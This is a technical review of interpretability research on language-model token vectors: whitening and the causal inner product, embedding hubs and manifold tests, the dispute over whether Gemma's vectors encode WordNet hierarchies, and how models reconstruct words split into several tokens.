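Park and colleagues compared the causal inner product with the ordinary one by plotting both for all pairs of their concepts. In Llama 2, most pairs of separable concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product and, to the researchers' surprise, under the ordinary one too. They suggest that the starting values of the vectors, or some side effect of training, may have kept the variance similar in all directions, in which case whitening would change little.

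The causal inner product still did better on some concepts. The direction from common to uncommon words had large ordinary inner products with many concepts that should be separable from it, and whitening made these much smaller. Only the causal inner product showed that English–French is related to French–German and French–Spanish, as expected since all three involve French.

The difference was much larger in Gemma 2B, where the ordinary inner product did not reflect the relations between concepts but the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest that the zero point of Gemma's vectors may matter because Gemma also uses them as embeddings. This can't be the whole explanation, since shifting all the vectors equally doesn't change the differences between them that define the concepts. The comparison shows that unwhitened angles can be informative in one model and misleading in another.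 Small causal inner products between separable concepts are weaker evidence than they look if whitening makes unrelated sets of words orthogonal anyway. Whether whitening does this is central to the dispute over Gemma's word categories.

Park and colleagues also used whitening to change the model's output. They added a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, where W is the male–female concept, to the final hidden state for prompts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the ratio of "King" to "king". By the softmax formula, the change in the log ratio of two words' probabilities is a multiple of the causal inner product between the concept's direction and the difference between the words' vectors. The test therefore shows that the measured angles have practical consequences, but it does not independently validate them.

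The full list of likely next tokens is more informative than a comparison of only "king" and "queen", and it includes word fragments. For "The prince matured and eventually became the", a moderate change made "em" and "r" the two most likely tokens, ahead of "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues interpret these fragments as the beginnings of words such as "emperor" and "ruler".

### Challenges to whitening since 2025

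Recent work disagrees about whether to whiten. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats ordinary and whitened geometry as two options to try. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) supports whitening. Its evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of a few features. When trained on unembedding vectors without whitening, the network learned features with no coherent meaning. The paper illustrates this with examples, so the size of the effect is unclear.

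Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, object that whitening can make the measurement worse. Whitening shrinks vectors along the directions in which they vary most and stretches them along those in which they vary least. This does harm if the strong directions carry meaning and the weak ones mostly noise. In models that turn images and captions into vectors, they found that the strongest directions accounted for 66 to 69 per cent of the vectors' squared length before whitening and 9 to 27 per cent after it.

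The same arithmetic applies to token vectors, which they did not study. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the 100 strongest of Gemma's 2,048 directions account for 5 per cent of the total variance afterwards, whatever their share was before. Whether this is harmful depends on what the strong directions represent. If they mainly reflect word frequency or the difference between words and code, shrinking them could make meaning easier to see. The improvement for the common–uncommon direction in Llama 2 suggests that this sometimes happens.

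A more fundamental challenge comes from the group that proposed the causal inner product. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two hidden states should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. For a small change δ in a hidden state λ, the difference between the old and new predictions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

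½ δᵀ Cov[γ | λ] δ.

Cov[γ | λ] is also a covariance of unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by the probability the model gives it in the context represented by λ. After "He is my", the tokens "father" and "friend" have a lot of influence and a Cyrillic letter has almost none. The uniform covariance used for whitening is the special case λ = 0, where every token gets the same score and therefore the same probability, whereas a trained model's predictions are normally far from uniform.

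No single inner product is therefore right for every context. Park, Nief and colleagues illustrate this by finding the midpoint between two contexts in two ways. The next token should be "Paris" in one context and "Berlin" in the other. Averaging the hidden states makes tokens that suit both contexts, such as "the", more likely and the two city names less likely. Averaging the expected unembedding vectors mixes the two sets of predictions, so both cities remain likely. In a flat space, which has the same inner product everywhere, the two midpoints would coincide.

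They also criticise the earlier steering tests, because the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "King" can stay constant while both lose probability to other tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, they compared a method based on the new geometry with adding a concept vector to the hidden state. For one prompt that ended "to build and", they tried to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the vector moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while the new method moved it directly between the verb forms. For other concepts, the new method also preserved unrelated predictions better.

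This is evidence about steering rather than about the similarity of words. The main experiments do not compare the new method with whitening, and the new geometry does not give a single similarity score for " dog" and " cat". If the model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", Cov[γ | λ] contains no variation between male and female words, and the researchers have to add a small constant to the matrix before they can use it. Still, their argument removes much of the reason for treating one vocabulary-wide covariance as the model's own measure of similarity.

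### Are a token's nearest neighbours meaningful?

Many studies list the tokens closest to a given token instead of using concept directions. Arbitrary distances affect these lists too, and so does the high dimensionality of the space. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, the distances between random points are almost equal. Points slightly nearer the centre than the rest then become "hubs", which are among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated points.

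Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They counted a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. Comparisons between unembedding vectors generally produced unhelpful hubs, and the researchers advise against making such comparisons without correcting for hubs. Predictions also had hubs, but these were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often sensible guesses. Pythia was right 39 per cent of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28 per cent when it was not.

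*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the more basic assumption, made by many methods, that data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. The null hypothesis is that the embeddings around each token form such a surface, without sharp curves.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension k, this number grows roughly as r^k, so doubling r multiplies the count by about four in two dimensions and about eight in three. Plotting the count against r on logarithmic scales then gives a straight line with slope k. The test rejects the null hypothesis for that token if the slope changes significantly, at a level of 0.001.

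Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser "fibre bundle" hypothesis, which allows the dimension to differ between short and long range. A narrow strip of paper, for example, looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as the distance grows, so the test rejects it only if the slope rises significantly.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Median dimension, short range | Median dimension, long range |
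|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test thus rejects a smooth neighbourhood for only about one token in a thousand. Without a correction for testing so many tokens, a significance level of 0.001 would produce about 50 false rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral, close to the numbers observed. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, multiplying the smallest p-value in each model by the number of tokens would still give a value below 0.01. One irregular token is enough to show that the vocabulary does not form a smooth, gently curved surface. The evidence that irregularities are common is much weaker, although, as Robinson and colleagues stress, a neighbourhood that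 passes the test is not necessarily smooth.

Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. An example from GPT-2 is "aunder", a fragment of "launder". Vocabularies contain many such tokens, so this would be informative only if they were more common among the irregular tokens than in the vocabulary as a whole. Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregularities may come from words with several meanings, but the test does not identify a cause.

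A rejection means the neighbourhood either has a break or curves sharply. Small differences in distance are then a poor guide to similarity, and a list of the ten nearest tokens may mix largely unrelated groups. The large variation in dimension affects ordinary tokens too, because the same radius can take in very different numbers of neighbours around two tokens. A cut-off that works for one word may therefore not work for another.

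The test uses ordinary distances between embeddings, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons it calls into question. Stretching the space cannot turn a smooth surface into a broken one, but it can change how sharply the surface curves and where the slope changes. Robinson and colleagues also expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

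## Word categories in Gemma's token vectors and the dispute over them

Park and colleagues used whitening in their largest test of whether a vocabulary's vectors reflect meaning. They used Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors to estimate concept vectors for 957 noun and verb categories from WordNet, then compared the arrangement of these concept vectors with WordNet's hierarchy. The results, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, closely matched their predictions. Critics objected that meaningless categories produce much the same geometry. Both sides are partly right. The study defines each category as a list of tokens, and such lists create some geometric patterns whatever the tokens mean.

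### The predicted geometry

Pairs such as "king" and "queen" define a direction for a contrast, but a concept such as "animal" has no natural opposite. Park and colleagues define it by the set of all tokens for animals. Under their definition, "mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every token in the mammal set is also in the animal set.

Adding a good concept vector for "animal" to the final hidden state should make animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds, or " dog" over " cat". Adding a vector ℓ changes the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), where g(y) is the whitened vector of token y. This is zero for every pair of animals only if all animals have the same inner product with ℓ. The same reasoning applies to any two tokens that are not animals. With a suitable zero point and a suitable length for the vector, the condition becomes

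ℓ_animal·g(y) = |ℓ_animal|² if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not.

" Dog" is then exactly as much an animal as " cat". Park and colleagues expect trained models to satisfy the condition only approximately.

The prediction about hierarchies follows from the same idea. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals. Adding ℓ_animal should not affect that contrast, so the two vectors must be at right angles:

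ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

If ℓ_animal is (2, 0), for example, ℓ_mammal could be (2, 1), which keeps the whole animal part and adds a part at right angles to it. Park and colleagues call this hierarchical orthogonality. They also predict that in longer chains, each step down the hierarchy should be at right angles to the step before it. Alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

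### Estimating a vector for each category

A category's token set also includes the words for everything below it in WordNet, with their variants. Park and colleagues whitened Gemma's vectors and moved the zero point to the average of the whole vocabulary, so that a random token should score about 0 on any concept vector. They then estimated the vector for category w as

ℓ_w = (u_w·m_w) u_w,

where m_w is the mean of the category's whitened vectors and u_w is a vector of length 1 in the direction S_w⁻¹m_w. The matrix S_w is the covariance of the category's vectors. This is a version of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates a group from the rest while keeping the group's own scores close together. If the mean is (2, 2) and the category's words have variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, the direction is (0.5, 2). It favours the second coordinate,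 on which the words agree more. A plain mean gave more variable scores.

Many categories have far fewer tokens than Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. Park and colleagues therefore used shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance matrix with one that has equal variances and no correlations.

### Results and controls

In their main test of the categories, Park and colleagues estimated a vector, ℓ_w, from 70 per cent of each category's tokens and scored the other 30 per cent on it. They divided the scores by |ℓ_w|², so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other tokens. The held-out members of most categories scored close to 1, and random tokens scored close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among tokens, the held-out scores fell to about 0. So the tokens in a category share something that tokens in a random list don't, although related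 forms of the same word could account for part of it.

They also compared whole categories. The concept vectors for "mammal" and "bird", which have the same parent, were similar, as were those of other categories close together in WordNet. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not between a category and its parent, because their token sets overlap however the vectors are assigned.

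To measure hierarchical orthogonality, they calculated the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The table shows the results for nouns.

| Vectors | Parent | Tokens used | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | true | all | near 0 |
| Gemma | random category | all | far from 0 |
| Shuffled | true | all | near 0 |
| Gemma | true | independent 70% samples | near 0 |
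| Shuffled | true | independent 70% samples | about −0.2 |

With complete token sets, the prediction holds for shuffled vectors as well as real ones. Park and colleagues recognised that this could be because the sets are nested, so they drew a separate 70 per cent sample for each category. A child category's sample then includes tokens missing from its parent's sample. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones no longer did, and they concluded that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

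The results for verbs, for longer chains and for nouns in Llama 3 8B were similar. When the researchers centred Gemma's vectors but did not whiten them, the orthogonality disappeared. They take this as support for the causal inner product, but one would also expect it if whitening had created the pattern.

### What the steering results add

Park and colleagues also tested whether the concept vectors can steer predictions. They took the difference between two category vectors, scaled it to length 1 and calculated how adding it to a hidden state would change the log ratio between tokens. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change, first for all pairs of tokens from the two categories and then for two of their subcategories.

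| Vector added | Change between these categories | Subcategories | Change between subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" typically makes an animal about 170 times more likely relative to a plant, but on average it favours neither mammals nor reptiles. Park and colleagues point out that the hidden state cancels out of the calculation, so the change is the same in every context. The table is therefore another measurement of the same token vectors rather than separate evidence of how the model behaves. Park and colleagues also used complete token sets here, so they measured the effect on the same tokens that defined the vector.

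Random lists could produce similar averages. If ℓ is the difference between the means of two lists, scaled to length 1, the average change equals the distance between the means. For random whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions, that distance is about √(2 × 2,048/100) ≈ 6.4 for two lists of 100 tokens and 9.1 for two lists of 50. The average change between two sublists would be about zero, because all sublists of a random list have the same expected inner product with its mean. The table includes no shuffled vectors for comparison.

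The standard deviations suggest that the plant–animal vector affects individual tokens more than the averages imply. Whitened vectors have variance 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The standard deviations for the subcategories are close to this, ranging from 1.14 to 1.54. The plant–animal vector typically raises or lowers the odds of a particular mammal relative to a particular reptile by a factor of about three.

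### How nested lists produce right angles

Park and colleagues explain in an appendix why shuffled vectors can pass the orthogonality test. Their derivation uses plain means, which they say are similar to their estimates. Suppose a parent list has N tokens, n of which form the child list, and every token has an independent random vector with d coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of two different tokens' vectors is then about 0, while the inner product of a token's vector with itself is about d.

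Let p be the mean of the parent list and c the mean of the child list. The product c·p averages the inner products of all nN pairs of a child token and a parent token. Only n of these pairs match a token with itself, so

c·p ≈ nd/(nN) = d/N.

Similarly, p·p averages N² pairs, of which N match, so

p·p ≈ Nd/N² = d/N.

The two are equal, and (c − p)·p is about zero whatever the size of the child list. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a parent list of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and a child list of the first three words.

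Something similar happens with real vectors. If a parent's tokens divide into subcategories, the parent's mean p is the average of the subcategory means c, weighted by size. The values of (c − p)·p, weighted the same way, must therefore add up to zero, even if individual values are not zero.

The discriminant method can remove even these deviations. When a list has fewer tokens than the space has dimensions, there is normally a direction along which all its tokens have exactly the same score. With strong shrinkage, the estimate approaches the plain mean, but with very little, it approaches the point nearest zero in the flat space that passes through the list's tokens. The child's point also lies in the parent's flat space, so the line from the parent's point to the child's is at right angles to the line from zero to the parent's point. At that limit, the prediction holds exactly for any nested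 lists and any vectors. Near-zero cosines from complete lists are therefore very weak evidence about meaning.

The same model predicts what happens with independent 70 per cent samples. Take a child list half the size of the parent list and measure everything in units of d/N. The expected value of c·p is still 1, because sampling removes matching pairs and other pairs in the same proportion. But each mean now comes from fewer tokens, so p·p rises to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 and c·c to 2/0.7 ≈ 2.86. This gives

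(c − p)·p ≈ 1 − 1.43 = −0.43,

|c − p|² ≈ 2.86 + 1.43 − 2 = 2.29,

cosine ≈ −0.43 / √(1.43 × 2.29) ≈ −0.24.

For a child category a quarter of its parent's size, the result is −0.16. Park and colleagues reported about −0.2 for shuffled vectors, so random vectors and sampling explain that control result well.

### What a cosine near zero shows

Random vectors cannot explain why the cosine for the real vectors stayed near 0 when the samples were independent, but a modest common component can. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part shared by the whole parent category and a random remainder, and the shared part has a tenth of the remainder's squared length. With 100 tokens in the parent list and 50 in the child list, the expected cosine is −0.08 instead of −0.24. The shared part makes p longer but leaves the sampling error unchanged, so the error has less effect on the cosine. Larger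 categories bring the cosine even closer to 0.

The child list in this example is an arbitrary half of the parent list and has no meaning of its own. So a cosine near 0 shows that the parent's tokens have something in common, which the held-out scores had already shown. It does not show that the model represents the child as a refinement of the parent. If the parent's sample contains close variants of tokens that were left out of it, those variants would also restore some of the nesting, and shuffling individual tokens would remove that effect too.

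The comparison with random parents doesn't show whether the true parents are special for semantic reasons, because subtracting an unrelated parent's vector creates a large negative cosine by itself. If two vectors of equal length have cosine ρ, the cosine between their difference and the vector that was subtracted is −√((1 − ρ)/2). For unrelated vectors, ρ is about 0, which gives about −0.71.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) uses this formula to interpret a test on hidden states. It applies Park and colleagues' estimator to texts about 32 mathematical structures, using two R1-Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Over 120 pairs of a concept and a more general one, the test cosine was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random pairs. If the vectors have equal lengths, the cosine similarity between the related concepts' own vectors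 was only 0.08 to 0.10. Completely nested sets of texts should have given a test cosine near 0, so the texts for a general concept probably did not include all those for the specific ones. Hierarchical orthogonality was absent here, but the difference from Gemma's vocabulary could also come from the use of hidden states and mathematical concepts.

Sibling categories, such as "mammal" and "bird", provide better evidence for a hierarchy in Gemma. Their vectors were more similar than those of categories further apart in WordNet. "Mammal" and "bird" have few tokens in common, so nesting cannot explain their similarity. A component shared equally by all nouns could not explain the result either, because it would not make siblings more similar than distant categories.

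### Emotions and nonsense

In 2024, the blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied Park and colleagues' code to other word lists. One set covered emotions, with lists for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". ChatGPT generated both sets. The resulting plots resembled those for animals, and even the nonsense categories formed simplices.

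Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues developed the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, written for ICLR 2025, and reported that random data give similar results. The paper's abstract calls the original findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

The emotion lists are the weakest part of the objection, because Park and colleagues' theory does not predict opposite vectors for joy and sadness. Words for joy do not belong to the category "sadness", so they should score about 0 on its vector, or somewhat more because both are emotions. The critics expected opposite vectors because the emotions are opposites, and they considered right angles a sign that the method had failed. Vectors at right angles can still represent a contrast within a category. For example, if joy is (1, 1) and sadness is (1, −1), their cosine is 0 and their mean, which could stand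 for emotion, is (1, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites.

The nonsense lists are a more serious problem, at least for the plots. Each nonsense category is part of the combined list of nonsense words, so the nesting should produce right angles. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, so almost any handful of lists will form a simplex in 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues drew their animal plots with vectors estimated from all the tokens on the lists, so the tokens clustered at each corner helped determine its position.

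The nonsense lists, however, are not a random sample of Gemma's vocabulary. Many of the examples are concrete nouns that a person might name when asked for random objects, while the vocabulary also contains code, punctuation and pieces of words. The words' vectors could therefore share a component even though the words are unrelated. Some words on the emotion lists, such as "enthrallment" and "prudishness", are also unlikely to be single tokens, so the estimates probably depend on a smaller set of more common words.

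### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

Golechha and colleagues blame whitening in a high-dimensional space for making "almost everything almost orthogonal". If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make every pair of token vectors exactly orthogonal. Nested lists of any tokens then satisfy the prediction, provided that each concept vector is the average of its tokens. If there are more tokens than dimensions, the vectors can't all be orthogonal, so they argue instead that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

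Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far more than it has dimensions. A short calculation shows how much this frees the angles between token vectors. If K tokens have whitened vectors of equal length in d dimensions, the variance is 1 in every direction, so the squared cosines between any one token and all K tokens, including itself, add up to K/d. When K equals d, the total is 1. The token's squared cosine with itself is already 1, so its vector must be at right angles to all the others.

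For Gemma, a token's squared cosines total 125, including 1 for its cosine with itself, which leaves 124 for the other tokens. These could all have cosines of about 0.022 or −0.022, as random vectors typically do. But 400 related tokens could also have cosines of 0.5, which would account for 100 of the total. Real whitened vectors differ in length, so these figures are only a guide. Still, whitening keeps the typical cosine small but does not determine which tokens are similar, so tokens for animals could be either similar or unrelated.

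Near-orthogonality alone also does not explain the central result. If a child's vector and its parent's vector were unrelated, the test would give about −0.71, as it does for random parents. Random vectors give 0 only if the child's tokens are also in the parent's list. The objection is right about complete lists because they meet both conditions.

The published controls counter the rest of the criticism. Random vectors fail the held-out test, show no similarity between siblings and give a cosine of about −0.2 when a separate 70 per cent sample is drawn for each category. Gemma's vectors give different results in all three tests.

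A commenter on the 2024 post suspected that ChatGPT's nonsense words were not random enough and repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but smaller ones than the animal categories, and the right angles in the two-dimensional plot were less clear. The smaller size is expected, because averaging 100 random whitened vectors leaves a mean with a length of about √(2,048/100) ≈ 4.5, while a component shared by a category's tokens remains after averaging and makes the mean longer. The size of a simplex relative to those from random lists of the same length is therefore more informative than its shape.

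### An explanation from co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart agree that Gemma's vectors reflect WordNet's hierarchy, but they argue that this does not require a special mechanism for representing hierarchies. In their account, the pattern comes from how often words appear near each other. They measure this with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and it cannot go above 2 or below −2. Because the formula allows for each word's frequency, two words do not get a high value just for being common.

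In English Wikipedia, the average of M falls with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 exp(−1.235d),

which gives 0.57 for one step, 0.17 for two and 0.01 for four. The decline is not just a matter of how specific the words' closest common category is, since it also appears among pairs for which that category is at the same level.

Word2vec is an older method that learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it in text. Earlier research showed that these vectors can be approximated from the leading eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector assigns a positive or negative number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much it contributes to the similarities between words.

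Nava and Wyart use a small tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Putting their curve's values for all pairs of these seven words into a matrix gives the following leading eigenvectors:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| all seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
| plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
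| flower against tree | 1.80 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 |

The other three eigenvalues are between 1.06 and 1.73, and their patterns involve differences between levels of the tree. The vectors therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broader splits come before narrower ones in any regular tree, as long as the average of M is positive and falls with distance. Exchanging two sibling branches leaves all distances unchanged, so each pattern can treat the branches alike or give them opposite signs. A broader split has a larger eigenvalue because it includes words from more levels, and related words on the same side reinforce each other.

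### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

To test this order, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each of 21 starting words, such as "organism" and "cognition". They compared the k leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those calculated from word vectors. Their measure, the average squared overlap between the two sets, is 1 if both sets span the same space and k/15, on average, for random directions.

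Word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors both matched the theory much better than shuffled vectors did. The match was also better than when the researchers shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, so it depends on each word's place in the hierarchy and not just on which words the tree contains. With smaller trees of seven words, they could test 144 starting words, and for most of them the real vectors matched better than vectors shuffled within the tree. A different formula for the decline with distance gave similar results.

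Gemma's vectors still fitted the theory without whitening, when Nava and Wyart only subtracted the vocabulary's average, but Park and colleagues' orthogonality had disappeared under the same treatment. This result is the most direct reply to the claim that whitening creates the hierarchy. However, it supports a gradual ordering from broad to narrow categories, not the exact right angles of Park and colleagues' original theory.

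Nava and Wyart also applied the orthogonality test to artificial vectors generated from their fitted curve. Using 70 per cent samples, they found cosines near 0 for true parents, as in Gemma, although not exactly 0 even without noise. They conclude that the result need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The test is easy to pass, since any sufficiently strong common component brings the cosine close to 0. The predicted order of the eigenvectors is better evidence for their theory because common components alone would not produce it.

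A subword tokeniser cannot have caused the pattern in the word2vec vectors, because Nava and Wyart split Wikipedia into unbroken strings of letters. They then counted whole words that occurred within 16 words of each other, ignoring words that are not nouns in WordNet. Variants of the same word did not cause the pattern in Gemma either, because the researchers used one token for each dictionary form. The choice of words still depended on Gemma's tokeniser, because they kept only nouns that were single tokens and had unambiguous meanings. This left 11,735 nouns, and rarer words might be arranged differently.

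The theory also leaves open how Gemma acquired the pattern. Its mathematics applies to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart write that extending it to the training of modern language models remains a challenge. Under their account, the hierarchy can still reflect meaning. "Bird" and "fish" occur in similar texts largely because of what they mean, so a model can learn about meaning from co-occurrence. But their results call into question Park and colleagues' functional explanation, that the vectors are arranged this way because it lets the model change one concept without affecting others.

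The pattern was much weaker in hidden states, though it still matched the theory better than chance. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a small Llama 3 model single words and phrases such as "Animal" and "Sea Turtle" and took the hidden state at the last token, halfway through the layers. The match may be weaker partly because the prompts had capital letters and no space before them, while the researchers had preferred lower-case, space-prefixed tokens when choosing the words. A noun that is a single token in running text may be split in such a prompt, so that the last token is only a piece of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) deliberately includes names that span several tokens.

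## How models rebuild a word from its pieces

The vocabulary has no vector for "northeastern", but a model that reads the word computes a hidden state for each of its pieces. In every layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the current one, and then a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. Only attention can therefore combine information from different pieces of a word.

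The models in this section process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "he" in "_n", "ort", "he", "astern" cannot reflect the "astern" that follows. The last piece is the first position where the hidden state can reflect the whole word, and most researchers look for the word there. Their experiments suggest that the hidden state at "astern" starts as the vector of a fragment and becomes something close to a vector for "northeastern" within a few layers. The layer numbers below start at 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

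### Token erasure

In 2024, Feucht and colleagues found early signs of this change in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each layer, they trained separate linear probes on a token's hidden state to predict that token, each of the three tokens before it and the one after it. If the hidden state at "astern" merely collected the earlier pieces, a probe should be able to predict "he" from it.

Feucht and colleagues tested their probes on factual prompts about subjects such as "Star Wars". At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. The drop was much smaller at a subject's first and middle tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped in the same way at the last tokens of split words in Wikipedia text. The researchers call this token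 erasure, and they interpret it as a by-product of the model forming a representation of the whole word or name.

Erasure is also the basis of their search for groups of tokens that each model treats as a unit, its implicit vocabulary. For a group of n tokens from position p to position q, the erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n).

The sum covers every position t in the group and the offsets i = −1 and i = −2. The quantity δ(t, i) is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probe's probability for the correct token at position t + i. The sign s is +1 if that token belongs to the group and −1 if it comes before the group. A high score should therefore mean that the model has erased information about the group's tokens but not about the tokens just before them.

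For a two-token word, two of the five terms measure erasure inside the word, so that erasure can contribute at most 0.4 to the score. If the probability of both tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the score is 1.6/5 = 0.32. The word "dramatic", which is two tokens in Llama 2, scored 0.582 in one example. At least 0.182 of that must come from the terms with a minus sign, which raise the score when tokens before the word become easier to read, so the score doesn't measure erasure alone.

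An algorithm cut each document into high-scoring segments, and the researchers listed the segments that occurred more than once. The list for Llama 2 contained plausible units such as "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", along with fragments such as "0 Women" and "enn State". It included only 1.6 per cent of the split words in the Wikipedia articles, and the list for Llama 3 only 0.1 per cent. Using layer 5 or 13 instead of layer 9 reduced Llama 2's figure to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. The erasure pattern is good evidence that models process the end of a word differently, but the score is a poor way to identify the words a model has learned.

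### The inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) propose that a model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. Their first experiment tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 words that the tokeniser splits from a collection of books and made non-words by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each hidden state as a word or a non-word, based on the four most similar examples in its training data.

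At the last piece, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose rapidly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent in layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model recognises complete words rather than familiar sequences of tokens. The comparison supports this conclusion but does not settle it, because at the second-to-last piece there are also fewer pieces from which to judge whether a sequence is familiar. Some of the errors also suggest that familiarity plays a part, since the classifier labelled the rare word "Unitarianism" as gibberish and the invented "nonwith" as a word.

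The researchers next tried to identify the word itself. They took words that are single tokens, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They compared the model's hidden state at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary and counted a success if the closest one belonged to the original word. In a second version, they introduced a spelling mistake, which usually makes the tokeniser split the word. For example, they changed "development" to "develpoment", which the tokeniser split into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment".

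This method cannot work for words that the tokeniser normally splits, because they have no embedding of their own to match. For these words, the researchers prompted the model with "Repeat this word twice" and inserted the hidden state of the word's last piece where the word should be. The model succeeded if it produced all the pieces of the original word.

| Words given to Llama 2 7B | Most successful layers | Success there | Success in at least one layer |
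|---|---|---|---|
| single-token words, artificially split | 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| single-token words, misspelled | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| naturally split words | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because the model never received such a vector as input during training. It also qualifies the idea of erasure, since a hidden state from which the model can spell out a word must still contain information about the pieces, even if a linear probe cannot read it. Successful repetition therefore shows that the vector identifies the word, but not that it represents the word's meaning. The 22.6 per cent of words that the model never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon, or the prompt may have failed to extract them.

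### Attention first, then feed-forward layers

Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention between the pieces of 5,571 words naturally split in two. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece attended to the first more than a single-token word attends to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less. The pattern was mixed after that, with more attention again in six of the later layers. The model seems to collect information from the first piece quickly and then make little use of it through the middle layers.

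Feed-forward layers then appear to produce a representation of the whole word. For 70 per cent of the misspelled words, the output of at least one feed-forward layer matched the correctly spelled word, usually a few layers before the hidden state did. The researchers then artificially split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the full word, which came from about 5 per cent of the layers. Successful identification fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. Some of this fall is unsurprising, because the researchers used the same kind of match to choose which outputs to remove and to measure success.

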